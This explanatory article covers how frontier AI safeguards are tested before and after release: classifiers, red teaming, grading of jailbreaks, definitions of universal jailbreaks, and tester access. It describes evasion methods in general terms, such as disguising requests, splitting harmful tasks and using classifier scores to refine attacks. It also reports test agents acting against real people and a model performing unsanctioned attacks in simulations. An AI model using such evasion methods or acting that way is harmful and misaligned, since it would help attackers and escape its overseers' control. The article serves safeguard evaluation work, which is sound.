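# Testing the safeguards of frontier AI models before and after release

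## What safeguards are and what changes when a model is released

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what these models can do is both useful and dangerous. A model that can find weaknesses in a hospital's network for the hospital's engineers can find them equally well for a criminal. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are technical and procedural measures meant to stop users from getting harmful information from a model or having it carry out harmful actions. Safeguard testing means trying to defeat these measures, both before release and for as long as people use the model.

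A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a safeguarded model give help its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks work for only one kind of request. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of requests, though evaluators differ on what counts as universal. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines a universal jailbreak as a procedure that rewrites a question so that the model answers as fully as it would without restrictions. The procedure must be automatic or trivially easy for a person to carry out. A red team is the group of people or programs that a developer employs to look for jailbreaks and report them.

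### One request through the layers

Suppose a user asks a model to combine several software flaws into a working attack on a company's servers. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with a series of defences against such a request, and the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI run in 2026 have much in common with those defences.

The defence starts during training, when the hypothetical developer teaches the model to decline dangerous requests (refusal training). At sign-up, the developer checks each customer's identity, so that a person who loses one account cannot easily open another.

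When a user sends a request, an input classifier examines it before it reaches the model. A classifier is a separate automated system, usually much smaller than the main model, that judges whether material looks harmful and blocks it if so. The input classifier should reject a harmful request immediately and log the incident. If the user has disguised the request well enough to get past the classifier, the model may still refuse because of its refusal training. If the model answers, an output classifier examines the question and the answer together before the user sees anything. Checking the answer matters because an innocent-looking question can still produce text that is plainly attack code. A block need not end the conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes notifying the user and passing the blocked request to an older, less capable model.

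The remaining layers deal with the user rather than the individual message. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban; in the worst cases, a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Later review of logs can also expose misuse that no check on a single message would catch. In *Same Request, Different Outcome*, the security firm Irregular shows that three frontier models refused one cybersecurity request and complied with another that asked for identical actions, purely because the stated intent differed. A malicious user can get past such checks by lying about intent or by splitting a harmful job into pieces that each look harmless. The developer needs logs to find this misuse afterwards, and VKTR reported that Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. Monitoring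 can also work while a task is running. OpenAI's listed protections for GPT-6 Astra include monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity.

Developers combine these measures because each of them can fail, an approach that engineers call defence in depth. If an input classifier and an output classifier each missed one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only one in a hundred. But an attacker will look for a disguise that fools both. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) depicts the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through when the holes line up.

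Stricter layers produce more false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things, so a classifier that catches more attackers will also stop more honest engineers. Anthropic deliberately accepts some false positives, setting its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign as a safety margin against harmful ones.

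### System, access and maintenance

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sorts safeguards by function in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which also sets out a five-step process for testing them. System safeguards, such as refusal training and the two classifiers, prevent someone who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep dangerous people from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other measures working over time. Examples include offering a bounty for reported jailbreaks and retraining the model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks, as Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer does.

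The division is useful because different safeguards need different tests. A red team can attack a classifier in an afternoon, but it cannot easily test bans in the same session because testers who keep losing accounts would spend the time opening new ones. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the testers' accounts open, telling them when they would have lost one, and adding a time penalty. A separate team would then work out how long a banned user would need to get back in. Maintenance is even harder to test in advance because it involves responding to attacks that nobody has invented yet.

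Developers have begun to make similar distinctions in their reports. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which documents a model for biological research, treats "trust-based access" separately from model behaviour and system safeguards.

AISI's scheme leaves out protection against theft of the model. That protection matters because most safeguards work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without classifiers or account controls and can train it further to weaken its refusals.

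### Two evaluations that answer different questions

A safeguard evaluation measures whether an attacker can get past a model's safeguards, whereas a capability evaluation measures what the model could do for an attacker without them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses capability evaluations to assess whether protections are necessary and red teaming to assess whether they are sufficient.

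Capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations call for different versions of the same model. Capability evaluators use a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards and answers every request, because a refusal can look much like a lack of knowledge. *Issue Brief*, a taxonomy of safety tests from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends giving these evaluators every available tool, including further training of the model, so that they find the upper limit of what it can do. Safeguard evaluators test the protected model, mainly by trying different prompts, and use the helpful-only model as a baseline for grading its answers. Clymer and colleagues propose grading each answer that a red team extracts on a scale from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the helpful-only model's. Without that comparison, a tester could mistake a vague or wrong answer for a successful jailbreak.

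GPT-6 Astra shows how much the two results can differ. In OpenAI's capability tests, as described in eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model discovered unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. When an ordinary user asks for the same thing, the safeguards apply. The capability result doesn't measure how well they work, so OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on the successor model, covers capabilities and safeguards in separate parts.

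A developer can argue that a model is safe to release by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. For several years developers relied on the first argument, so safeguard evaluations mattered less. A jailbreak was more embarrassing than dangerous, because the model had few dangerous capabilities to unlock. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, dates the shift to the second argument to a few months of 2025. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4, released in May, might have dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI said the same about ChatGPT Agent in July, as did Google DeepMind about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI about Grok 4 in August.

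Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon, though none had shown that the models would. Once a developer cannot rule out the danger, its case for release depends on the safeguards, and a single universal jailbreak could invalidate that case. The same happened with cybersecurity in 2026. OpenAI says it is applying the same principle to Astra's hacking skills that it followed for biology in June 2025.

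As developers came to rely more on safeguards, not all of them published correspondingly more evidence that the safeguards worked. According to ailabwatch, Anthropic and OpenAI published decent evidence in 2025 that their safeguards against biological misuse were robust, though not a complete argument. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its own, and xAI said that it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked. This is one critic's reading, but outsiders cannot assess a safeguard that the developer has not described.

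### Who does the testing

Developers run their own red teams and see more of the system than anyone else, but they are also judging their own work. AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models from several companies before and after release. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, it began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Secretary of Commerce re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of its published work carries that name, but the centre has since been renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the new name, describes how the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and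 chemical weapons.

Non-profits such as Redwood Research, where Clymer worked on the example safety case, contribute methods as well as criticism. Paid firms such as Irregular provide security specialists. Independent researchers attack models out of curiosity or for money, often through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting ways to break the safeguards. Most of these groups can be involved in testing a single release. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and third-party organisations had all attacked its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models before launch.

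### What release changes

Pre-deployment evaluation is testing done before a model reaches its intended users, and post-deployment evaluation is testing or observation done while they are using it. Release changes the conditions under which people attack a model's safeguards, even if the safeguards themselves stay the same.

The most obvious change at release is who attacks the safeguards. A red team is a group of known people working under an agreement. After release, anyone who can open an account may try, and in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute expects both the number of people trying and the range of methods to grow. The variety of attackers matters as much as their number. The safety case of Clymer and colleagues concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and it assumes that red-team members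 are more competent on average. If the assumption holds, the test probably errs on the side of caution for novices, but it gives much less assurance about skilled, well-funded criminal groups, which the public will also include.

Release also gives attackers more time. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on it, VKTR reported. After release, a thousand users could roughly match that by trying for one hour each. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. According to developers' own figures, which Bengio and colleagues collected in late 2025, attackers who used specially crafted inputs to get round safeguards succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

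The system also changes after release. Developers connect the model to web browsers, code editors and company databases, and other firms build products on top of it. A classifier that works well on short conversations may do worse on a long task in which the model reads files and runs programs. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends repeating safeguard evaluations whenever a developer trains the model further, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system. The UK AI Security Institute also gives examples of changes that developers do not control, such as the release of new software for running models as agents and the discovery of new ways to get around safeguards.

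Jailbreak techniques also spread after release. Finding one may take an expert weeks, but copying it can take a minute, so the effort a red team needed to find an attack no longer measures the effort an attacker needs to use it. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the red team continue after launch and search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as a real attacker would.

Release also helps defenders by providing the first data on real use. Before release, a developer has to guess what malicious users will ask and how often harmless requests will trigger a classifier. Afterwards, it has logs, complaints, bounty reports and sometimes incidents. But an attack that fools every classifier, which is the kind the developer most needs to know about, raises no alarm, so the developer may learn of it only from an outside report or from the harm it does. Bengio and colleagues add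 that models change so quickly that it is hard to collect systematic evidence on how well safeguards work in practice.

Developers often release a model in stages, which makes these changes easier to manage. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, access to its Claude Mythos model, ITPro reported. Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first and to defenders more widely later.

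Google DeepMind recommends this kind of staging for most risks in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*: developers widen access step by step, watch what goes wrong, and tighten the protections accordingly. It makes an exception for severe harms, where waiting to observe the damage is not acceptable. Staging is also a weak test of safeguards, because trusted partners have little reason to attack the model and may not face the same defences as the public. For example, Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations, runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. A period without problems among Mythos 5 users is therefore poor evidence about the classifiers that only the public will face.

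## Defining what the safeguards must prevent and what counts as a failure

If nobody has defined a safeguard failure beforehand, people can argue indefinitely about whether one has occurred. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives that the model had apparently given. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) concluded that Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks had failed. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. The hacker also published what was allegedly the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, but Anthropic does not try to prevent leaks of that kind.

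The UK AI Security Institute makes this the first of the five steps in its process for evaluating safeguards:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve.
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use. It may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties involved.
3. It documents evidence that they work, such as red-team attacks on the whole system or on single components, tests on existing sets of harmful prompts, and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather this evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
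4. It plans regular retesting, because new jailbreaks can undo a good result.
5. It judges whether the evidence and the retesting plan together show that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it. The institute would like outside reviewers to see this reasoning, and the public to see a redacted version.

The fifth step depends heavily on the first. A developer can make almost any evidence fit a vague requirement.

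### From a usage rule to a requirement

Most developers already have usage rules, and the institute suggests starting from those. For example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. This moves the duty from the customer to the developer, but the requirement is still too vague to test, because "users" could mean anyone from a teenager to a foreign intelligence service. The institute therefore advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind and state their assumptions.

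Clymer and colleagues specify these details for their hypothetical developer. They cap the novice attacker's budget and count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts then narrow the harm from a broad category, such as cyber offence, to a particular route, such as writing a computer virus.

To take an invented example, a developer following this pattern might require its safeguards to stop a person with little hacking experience, three months to spare and less than $30,000 from getting enough help to build ransomware and use it against a hospital. The developer would assume that nobody has stolen the model and that identity checks make new accounts hard to open.

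A red team now knows how much it may spend on jailbreaks for sale, how long it should keep trying and what it should ask for. The phrase "enough help" is still vague. Clymer and colleagues address this by setting a ceiling on expected harm, which a developer might measure in deaths or financial damage per year, and asking whether the safeguards keep the risk below it.

### Building the set of requests

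The red team then needs a list of harmful requests to try. A ransomware attacker has to get into a network, spread through it, encrypt the files and avoid detection. If the list contained only requests for encryption code, the safeguards might block every one of them while the attacker still got plenty of help with the break-in. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the list to include requests for each stage of the attack, in the proportions a real attacker would make them. Experts can estimate those proportions, with help from studies of how people use a model on such tasks.

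Some harms can be carried out in too many ways to test them all. For these, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to innocent work. If users cannot jailbreak the model for those tasks, they probably cannot do so for the others, though the developer would have to support that inference with evidence or expert judgement.

The people who build the safeguards should not see the requests, or they may tune the safeguards to the test. Some requests are too dangerous to show even to a red team. A developer can substitute milder ones if it can justify the swap, for instance by showing that it trained the safeguards just as thoroughly to refuse the milder requests.

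Building a set of test requests takes considerable judgement. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of 180 requests that the research organisation FAR.AI built to compare commercial models, both covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The harmful intent is obvious in one set, while the requests in the other give no sign of the user's purpose and are harmful because of their technical content alone.

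FAR.AI drafted the technical requests with a jailbroken open-weight model, rated them with three other models, and then had two outside experts review each one. The experts considered, among other things, whether someone could make the request sound innocent without changing its substance. A request for help getting a gun for a mass shooting fails this check because, without the stated purpose, it is an ordinary question about getting a gun.

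The experts disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones. Timm and colleagues respond that almost every request in these domains was classified as harmful by every model, and that the models did not comply without a jailbreak. This is a fair defence when the aim is to compare models, but slightly circular, because it uses the models' own classifications as part of the evidence that the requests are harmful.

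FAR.AI's sets also sample topics, such as malware and denial of service, rather than following one attack from beginning to end. A jailbreak's success on most of them is serious, but does not establish that it would get a single attacker through a whole attack.

### Grading the answers

The simplest way to grade an answer, recording whether the model refused, misses some jailbreaks and wrongly counts other answers as jailbreaks. FAR.AI told its human graders that an answer containing working instructions can count as a jailbreak even if it opens with an apology. It told them not to count an answer that opens with "Sure, here's how" but then gives nothing useful, or one that answers a different harmful question from the one the attacker asked.

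A graded scale is better, with the helpful-only model's answer as the top of the scale. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such a scale for eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric listing the points that a harmful answer would contain. An answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half as many of these points as an answer from the helpful-only model, which has no safeguards. For example, if the helpful-only model's answer contained 20 points, a jailbroken answer needed at least 10.

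Half is an arbitrary cut-off, and points on a list are not equally useful to an attacker. In the earlier paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, red-teamers often got past the input classifier by replacing dangerous terms with vaguer ones. The answers contained key words from the rubric and scored well, but people who read them found that many lacked the detail needed to act on them.

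FAR.AI made its grading harder to game by using three automated graders. One scores how far the answer complies, a second scores how relevant it is to the attacker's goal, and a third scores how many of the harmful points in a rubric it contains. To count as a safeguard failure, an answer must score at least 0.75 out of 1 on compliance and relevance and 0.5 on the rubric.

But FAR.AI could access the models it tested only through their developers' interfaces, and it built the rubrics from a jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers. Its scores therefore measure whether an answer contains dangerous material, not how much of the tested model's full ability the attacker has recovered. Timm and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check the answers for accuracy.

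Accuracy matters because a novice who follows a wrong instruction loses time. Clymer and colleagues consider several ways to account for this in a test. The most realistic is to withhold the correct answer from red-teamers and penalise them heavily for each wrong submission. Their own safety case is more lenient and lets red-teamers resubmit every five minutes without penalty. An even more lenient option is to tell red-teamers the correct answer in advance so that they can spot the model's mistakes. The lenient versions make the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is safer than making them look stronger.

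### How often the graders are wrong

A large test produces too many answers for people to read, so another model usually grades them. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four such graders against 596 answers that people had labelled. A grader's precision is the share of the answers it flags as harmful that really are harmful, and its recall is the share of all harmful answers that it flags.

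A classifier trained to detect harmful answers had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it caught nearly all of them, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models prompted to act as graders had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06, so the worst missed about 94% of the harmful answers.

Gao suggests multiplying a reported attack success rate by the grader's precision. A 60% rate reported by the classifier would become about 50%. This doesn't correct for harmful responses that the grader misses, which were the chat models' main error. All three graders were small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger graders may do much better.

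A grader can have a respectable agreement rate and still be useless. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) gave the same answers to eight graders. One marked none of 900 answers as compliant, yet it agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time. This was possible because the reference grader marked at most 22% of the answers as compliant, so a grader that never used that label could still match it on the rest. On the paper's main sets of answers, the reported compliance rate varied by a factor of 22 to 25 depending on the grader. Counting how often a grader uses each label would reveal this fault at no cost.

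FAR.AI had its own red-teamers label 600 answers. A second person labelled a fifth of them, and the two sets of labels matched well, with a kappa of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The automated graders agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of the answers. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology. The labellers were experts in red teaming, not biology or chemistry, so they could judge whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it would work.

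A miss rate of 23.6% makes a big difference when jailbreaks are judged against a threshold. If a jailbreak works on 80% of requests and the graders' errors are evenly spread, it would score about 62%. To score 75%, FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, it would have to work on about 98% of requests. FAR.AI's counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, as Timm and colleagues say.

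### What makes a jailbreak universal

Developers often report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 at the end of June 2026. How reassuring this is depends on how "universal jailbreak" is defined.

Clymer and colleagues set the strictest standard for a universal jailbreak, requiring it to be equivalent to unrestricted access. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of the requests in at least one of its five domains. Anthropic's researchers have used a lower threshold, a majority of the target questions in one domain. In its post on Fable 5, Anthropic gives no percentage and describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors".

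Suppose a tester tries a technique on 72 cyber requests, the number FAR.AI uses for each domain. The model gives useful answers to 60 of them, or 83%, with about two thirds of the detail that a helpful-only model would provide. It refuses the other 12, all of which concern malware. This is a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's definition, and it also meets the majority threshold. It is not one by Clymer and colleagues' definition, because the answers are incomplete and the model refuses some requests. Under Anthropic's wording, it depends on what counts as a class. Using different definitions, a developer could truthfully report that no universal jailbreak exists while an outside tester reports that one does.

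Clymer and colleagues use their strict definition mainly to simulate the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether. For that purpose, the extreme assumption is the cautious one. Their test doesn't depend on this definition, since it records how many requests each red-teamer fulfils in a given time. The definition becomes lenient only when a developer uses it as a pass mark.

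Cunningham and colleagues report, as their headline result, that no attack on their final system got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. That would still be true if an attack had answered seven. They also count "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answer more than five of the eight at half the undefended model's rubric score.

### Where the line falls in cybersecurity

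Not everyone agrees on which cybersecurity requests are harmful. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data out of a network | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining higher privileges on a system | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
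| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

The first category contains things that help attackers far more than defenders, although Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them. High-risk dual use is harder to classify. Companies hire penetration testers to break into the companies' own systems, and these testers differ from criminals mainly in having permission, which a classifier cannot determine from the text.

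Anthropic classes finding a software flaw as low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find it too, and high-risk if they could not. This is sensible because defenders need to find flaws to fix them, and they gain little from a ban on what anyone can already do. But the same answer can change category when a competitor releases a better model, so a tester cannot grade it without also running the request on other models.

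Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government took the report seriously enough to impose export controls on the model. Anthropic found that less capable models could produce the same results and called it a borderline case involving routine defensive work, yet exploit development is on Anthropic's own list of high-risk activities. The code counts as a failure if judged by that list, but not if judged by what an attacker gained. A requirement should specify in advance which of these tests applies.

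### The other half of the requirement

A model that refuses everything would meet every requirement discussed so far, so a usable requirement also needs a limit on false positives. In the invented hospital example, the limit might be that the safeguards block no more than one in a thousand harmless requests from a fixed set written by working engineers.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model while Anthropic refined the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In Anthropic's testing, an August update reduced the number of biology requests that the system diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

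In that post, Anthropic defines a false positive as content the classifier flags outside its intended scope, and a false negative as content within the scope that it misses. The error rate therefore depends on how broadly the developer defines the scope. Dual-use virology is still within scope, so a classifier that blocks an honest virologist is working as Anthropic designed it, even though the virologist loses as much as if it had made a mistake. A developer can lower its reported false-positive rate by widening the scope, without helping any users.

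A shared test would make this harder. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report results on common benchmarks, including false-positive rates on benign prompts. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering the model, since different customers may face different safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues at least report a refusal rate on real traffic alongside the red-team results.

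### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Even a precise requirement does not establish how much a failure would matter. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should report what a model can do without its safeguards as well as how it behaves with them. They base this argument on four possible combinations of the two results.

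| | Protected model refuses | Protected model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability without safeguards** | Low risk, probably even if the developer publishes the weights | Perhaps safe now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous capability without safeguards** | Perhaps safe on the developer's own servers, if the weights stay secret | Unsafe to release until the safeguards improve |

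With only one of the two results, a reader knows the row or the column but not the cell.

Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models of the time. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. To measure compliance, they had a model rewrite these as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter marked as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75% on capability, against 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But GPT-4o complied with about half the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with 10 to 15%, so both measures are needed to distinguish o1 from the other models.

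The example illustrates the point well, but it used only 39 requests, so 10 to 15% is just four to six answers. It also measured how readily the models helped, not how well they would resist a determined attacker, so Bowen and colleagues also ask for robustness tests.

They also found that few companies reported both kinds of result in early 2025. OpenAI did for o1. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often that version refused, and Google reported only on the protected Gemini 1.5. Meta offered one vague sentence about chemical and biological risks, and DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of either kind of result for dangerous capabilities.

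Bowen and colleagues argue that testing a model's refusals is useful even if the model has no dangerous abilities, because the results also help people prepare for the next model, which may be dangerous. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that a developer needs only one good argument, so a lack of dangerous abilities makes testing refusals unnecessary. The objection has less force now that developers rely on safeguards and need a helpful-only model for grading anyway.

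Critics also point out that capability tests can miss abilities that a better prompt would bring out. Bowen and colleagues agree, and treat the results as lower bounds on what a model can do. They also agree that a helpful-only model is worth stealing, and say developers should guard it closely.

Deciding how much to publish is harder. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that detailed reports on biological risks could draw attention to ways of misusing a model, and proposes three tiers of disclosure. Similarly, Bowen and colleagues would let a company tell the public only whether a model had crossed a given threshold, as long as the company gave government evaluators the full methods and results.

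## Giving testers the system that users will get

Even when a requirement is precise, the developer must decide how much information to give testers, how long they will have and which version of the system they will attack. These choices affect how much can be learned from a failed attack. A tester who spent three days with an ordinary account has learned less than one who spent a month with the design documents, even if neither found a jailbreak. If the developer then retrains the classifiers the week before launch, both testers have learned little about the safeguards that users will get.

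### What each kind of access buys

The minimum access a developer can give testers is an ordinary customer account, with the usual refusals. FAR.AI had to work this way when it compared commercial models. The results are realistic, and the developer discloses nothing beyond what customers can see. But the tester often cannot tell whether the model declined a request or a classifier blocked it, and has to discover by trial and error what a patient attacker might learn over months.

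Knowing how the safeguards are designed makes up for some of the time testers lack. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic described giving American and British government testers details of how its safeguards fit together, documented vulnerabilities, and its detailed content policies. Few real attackers start with this much information, so the test is harsher, but its findings stay valid longer because they do not depend on the design staying secret.

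Anthropic also let these testers see classifier scores. A classifier typically gives each message a number and blocks it if the number passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a tester tries two disguises for the same request, which score 0.97 and 0.55. An ordinary user would see only that both were blocked, but the tester can see that the second nearly worked and try to improve it. Scores help testers find weaknesses sooner, but an attacker without them might need many times as long, so the testers' hours can understate the effort a real attack would take. A developer that reports how many hours its red team spent should also report whether the team could see the scores.

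In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI asked for a helpful-only version of the model alongside the version to be released, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off and train the model further. Besides helping testers grade answers, the helpful-only model helps them turn off one layer of safeguards at a time and see how much each contributes. In a hypothetical case, a technique might get answers to 4 of 100 harmful requests with every safeguard running, and to 70 with the classifiers off. Refusal training would then be contributing little against that technique, and anyone who found a way past the classifiers would get most of what they asked for. A tester with a customer's account could measure only the first figure.

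OpenAI has given AISI this kind of access. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that AISI received safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models and the written reasoning of OpenAI's internal monitoring models. OpenAI also turned off selected protections so that testers could attack the others separately.

Testers also need accounts that won't be banned for their attacks, as Clymer and colleagues suggested. AISI also wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them. But bans and later reviews of suspicious users depend on logs, so nobody can test those safeguards through an unlogged account. Testers probably need both logged and unlogged accounts.

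Help from the developer's staff also saves time. AISI asked for regular technical discussions with the people who know the model best, before and during testing, and for the developer's results to compare with its own. This help makes the testing somewhat less independent. Testers who start from the developer's list of known weaknesses may search near those and neglect others, so it would be sensible to have a few people start without the list.

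The time testers are given limits what they can do. AISI's 2024 scheme had three increasingly demanding levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Adding hand-built attacks and some expert red-teaming took one to two weeks of testing. Full expert red-teaming could take several weeks, and AISI reserved it for large jumps in capability or worrying results at the level below. A developer that gives outside testers one week will therefore get mostly automated testing, however good the testers are.

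AISI saves time by designing its tests and drafting its reports before it receives the model. This helps less with testing safeguards than with testing capabilities, because testers can write capability tests in advance but can only tune a jailbreak once they have a system to try it on.

Deep access is also risky because testers use a capable model without its usual restraints. AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026 disclosed that agents with open internet access and some safety filters turned off had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessed their design, and could resume most of the work.

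### How the tested system can differ from the released one

Developers often finish a model shortly before they release it, so testers who want several weeks may have to start on an earlier version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, but acknowledged that nobody had worked out how similar a proxy must be to the final model. Testers already use early versions. For example, the alignment tests that AISI published in November 2025 included a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

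An earlier version is only one of the possible mismatches.

| Difference | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint (a saved version from before training ended) | The released model answers requests that the tested one refused, or the reverse | Rerun the same requests and the best attacks on the released model |
| Unfinished or disabled classifiers | Users meet blocks that testers never saw, or miss blocks that testers did see | Get a list of the classifiers that were running, and repeat the attacks against the final set |
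| Different thresholds | The classifiers are the same, but the share of requests they block has changed | Compare block rates on a fixed mixture of harmful and harmless requests |
| Different product or cloud platform | One route blocks a request that another answers | Send the same requests by every route open to customers |
| Later updates | Results change although the model keeps its name | Retest at intervals, and whenever the developer adds a tool, a longer memory for text or customer fine-tuning |

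Evaluators sometimes deliberately test a system that differs from the one users will get. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers turned off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. Other language models simulated the whole setting, so no real system was at risk. Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The test provides evidence about the model's behaviour, but it did not measure whether Astra's classifiers would have stopped the attacks.

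The same applies to AISI's tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it, but AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states in its abstract that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public deployment. Someone who read only that a government institute tested Astra before release could easily assume, wrongly, that these tests checked the protections the public relies on.

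Thresholds and updates can matter just as much. After Anthropic's August 2026 update, Fable 5 answered many biology requests that the launch version had blocked, yet the model kept its name. If a red team had failed to break the launch version's safeguards, that result would have offered little assurance about the version users had in September.

Differences between products are harder to spot because the products may use the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. A cloud company that resells a model may also run its own identity checks and keep its own logs. The results of a developer's test of its chat application would then apply to the model's refusals on the cloud platform, but not necessarily to the classifiers or bans there.

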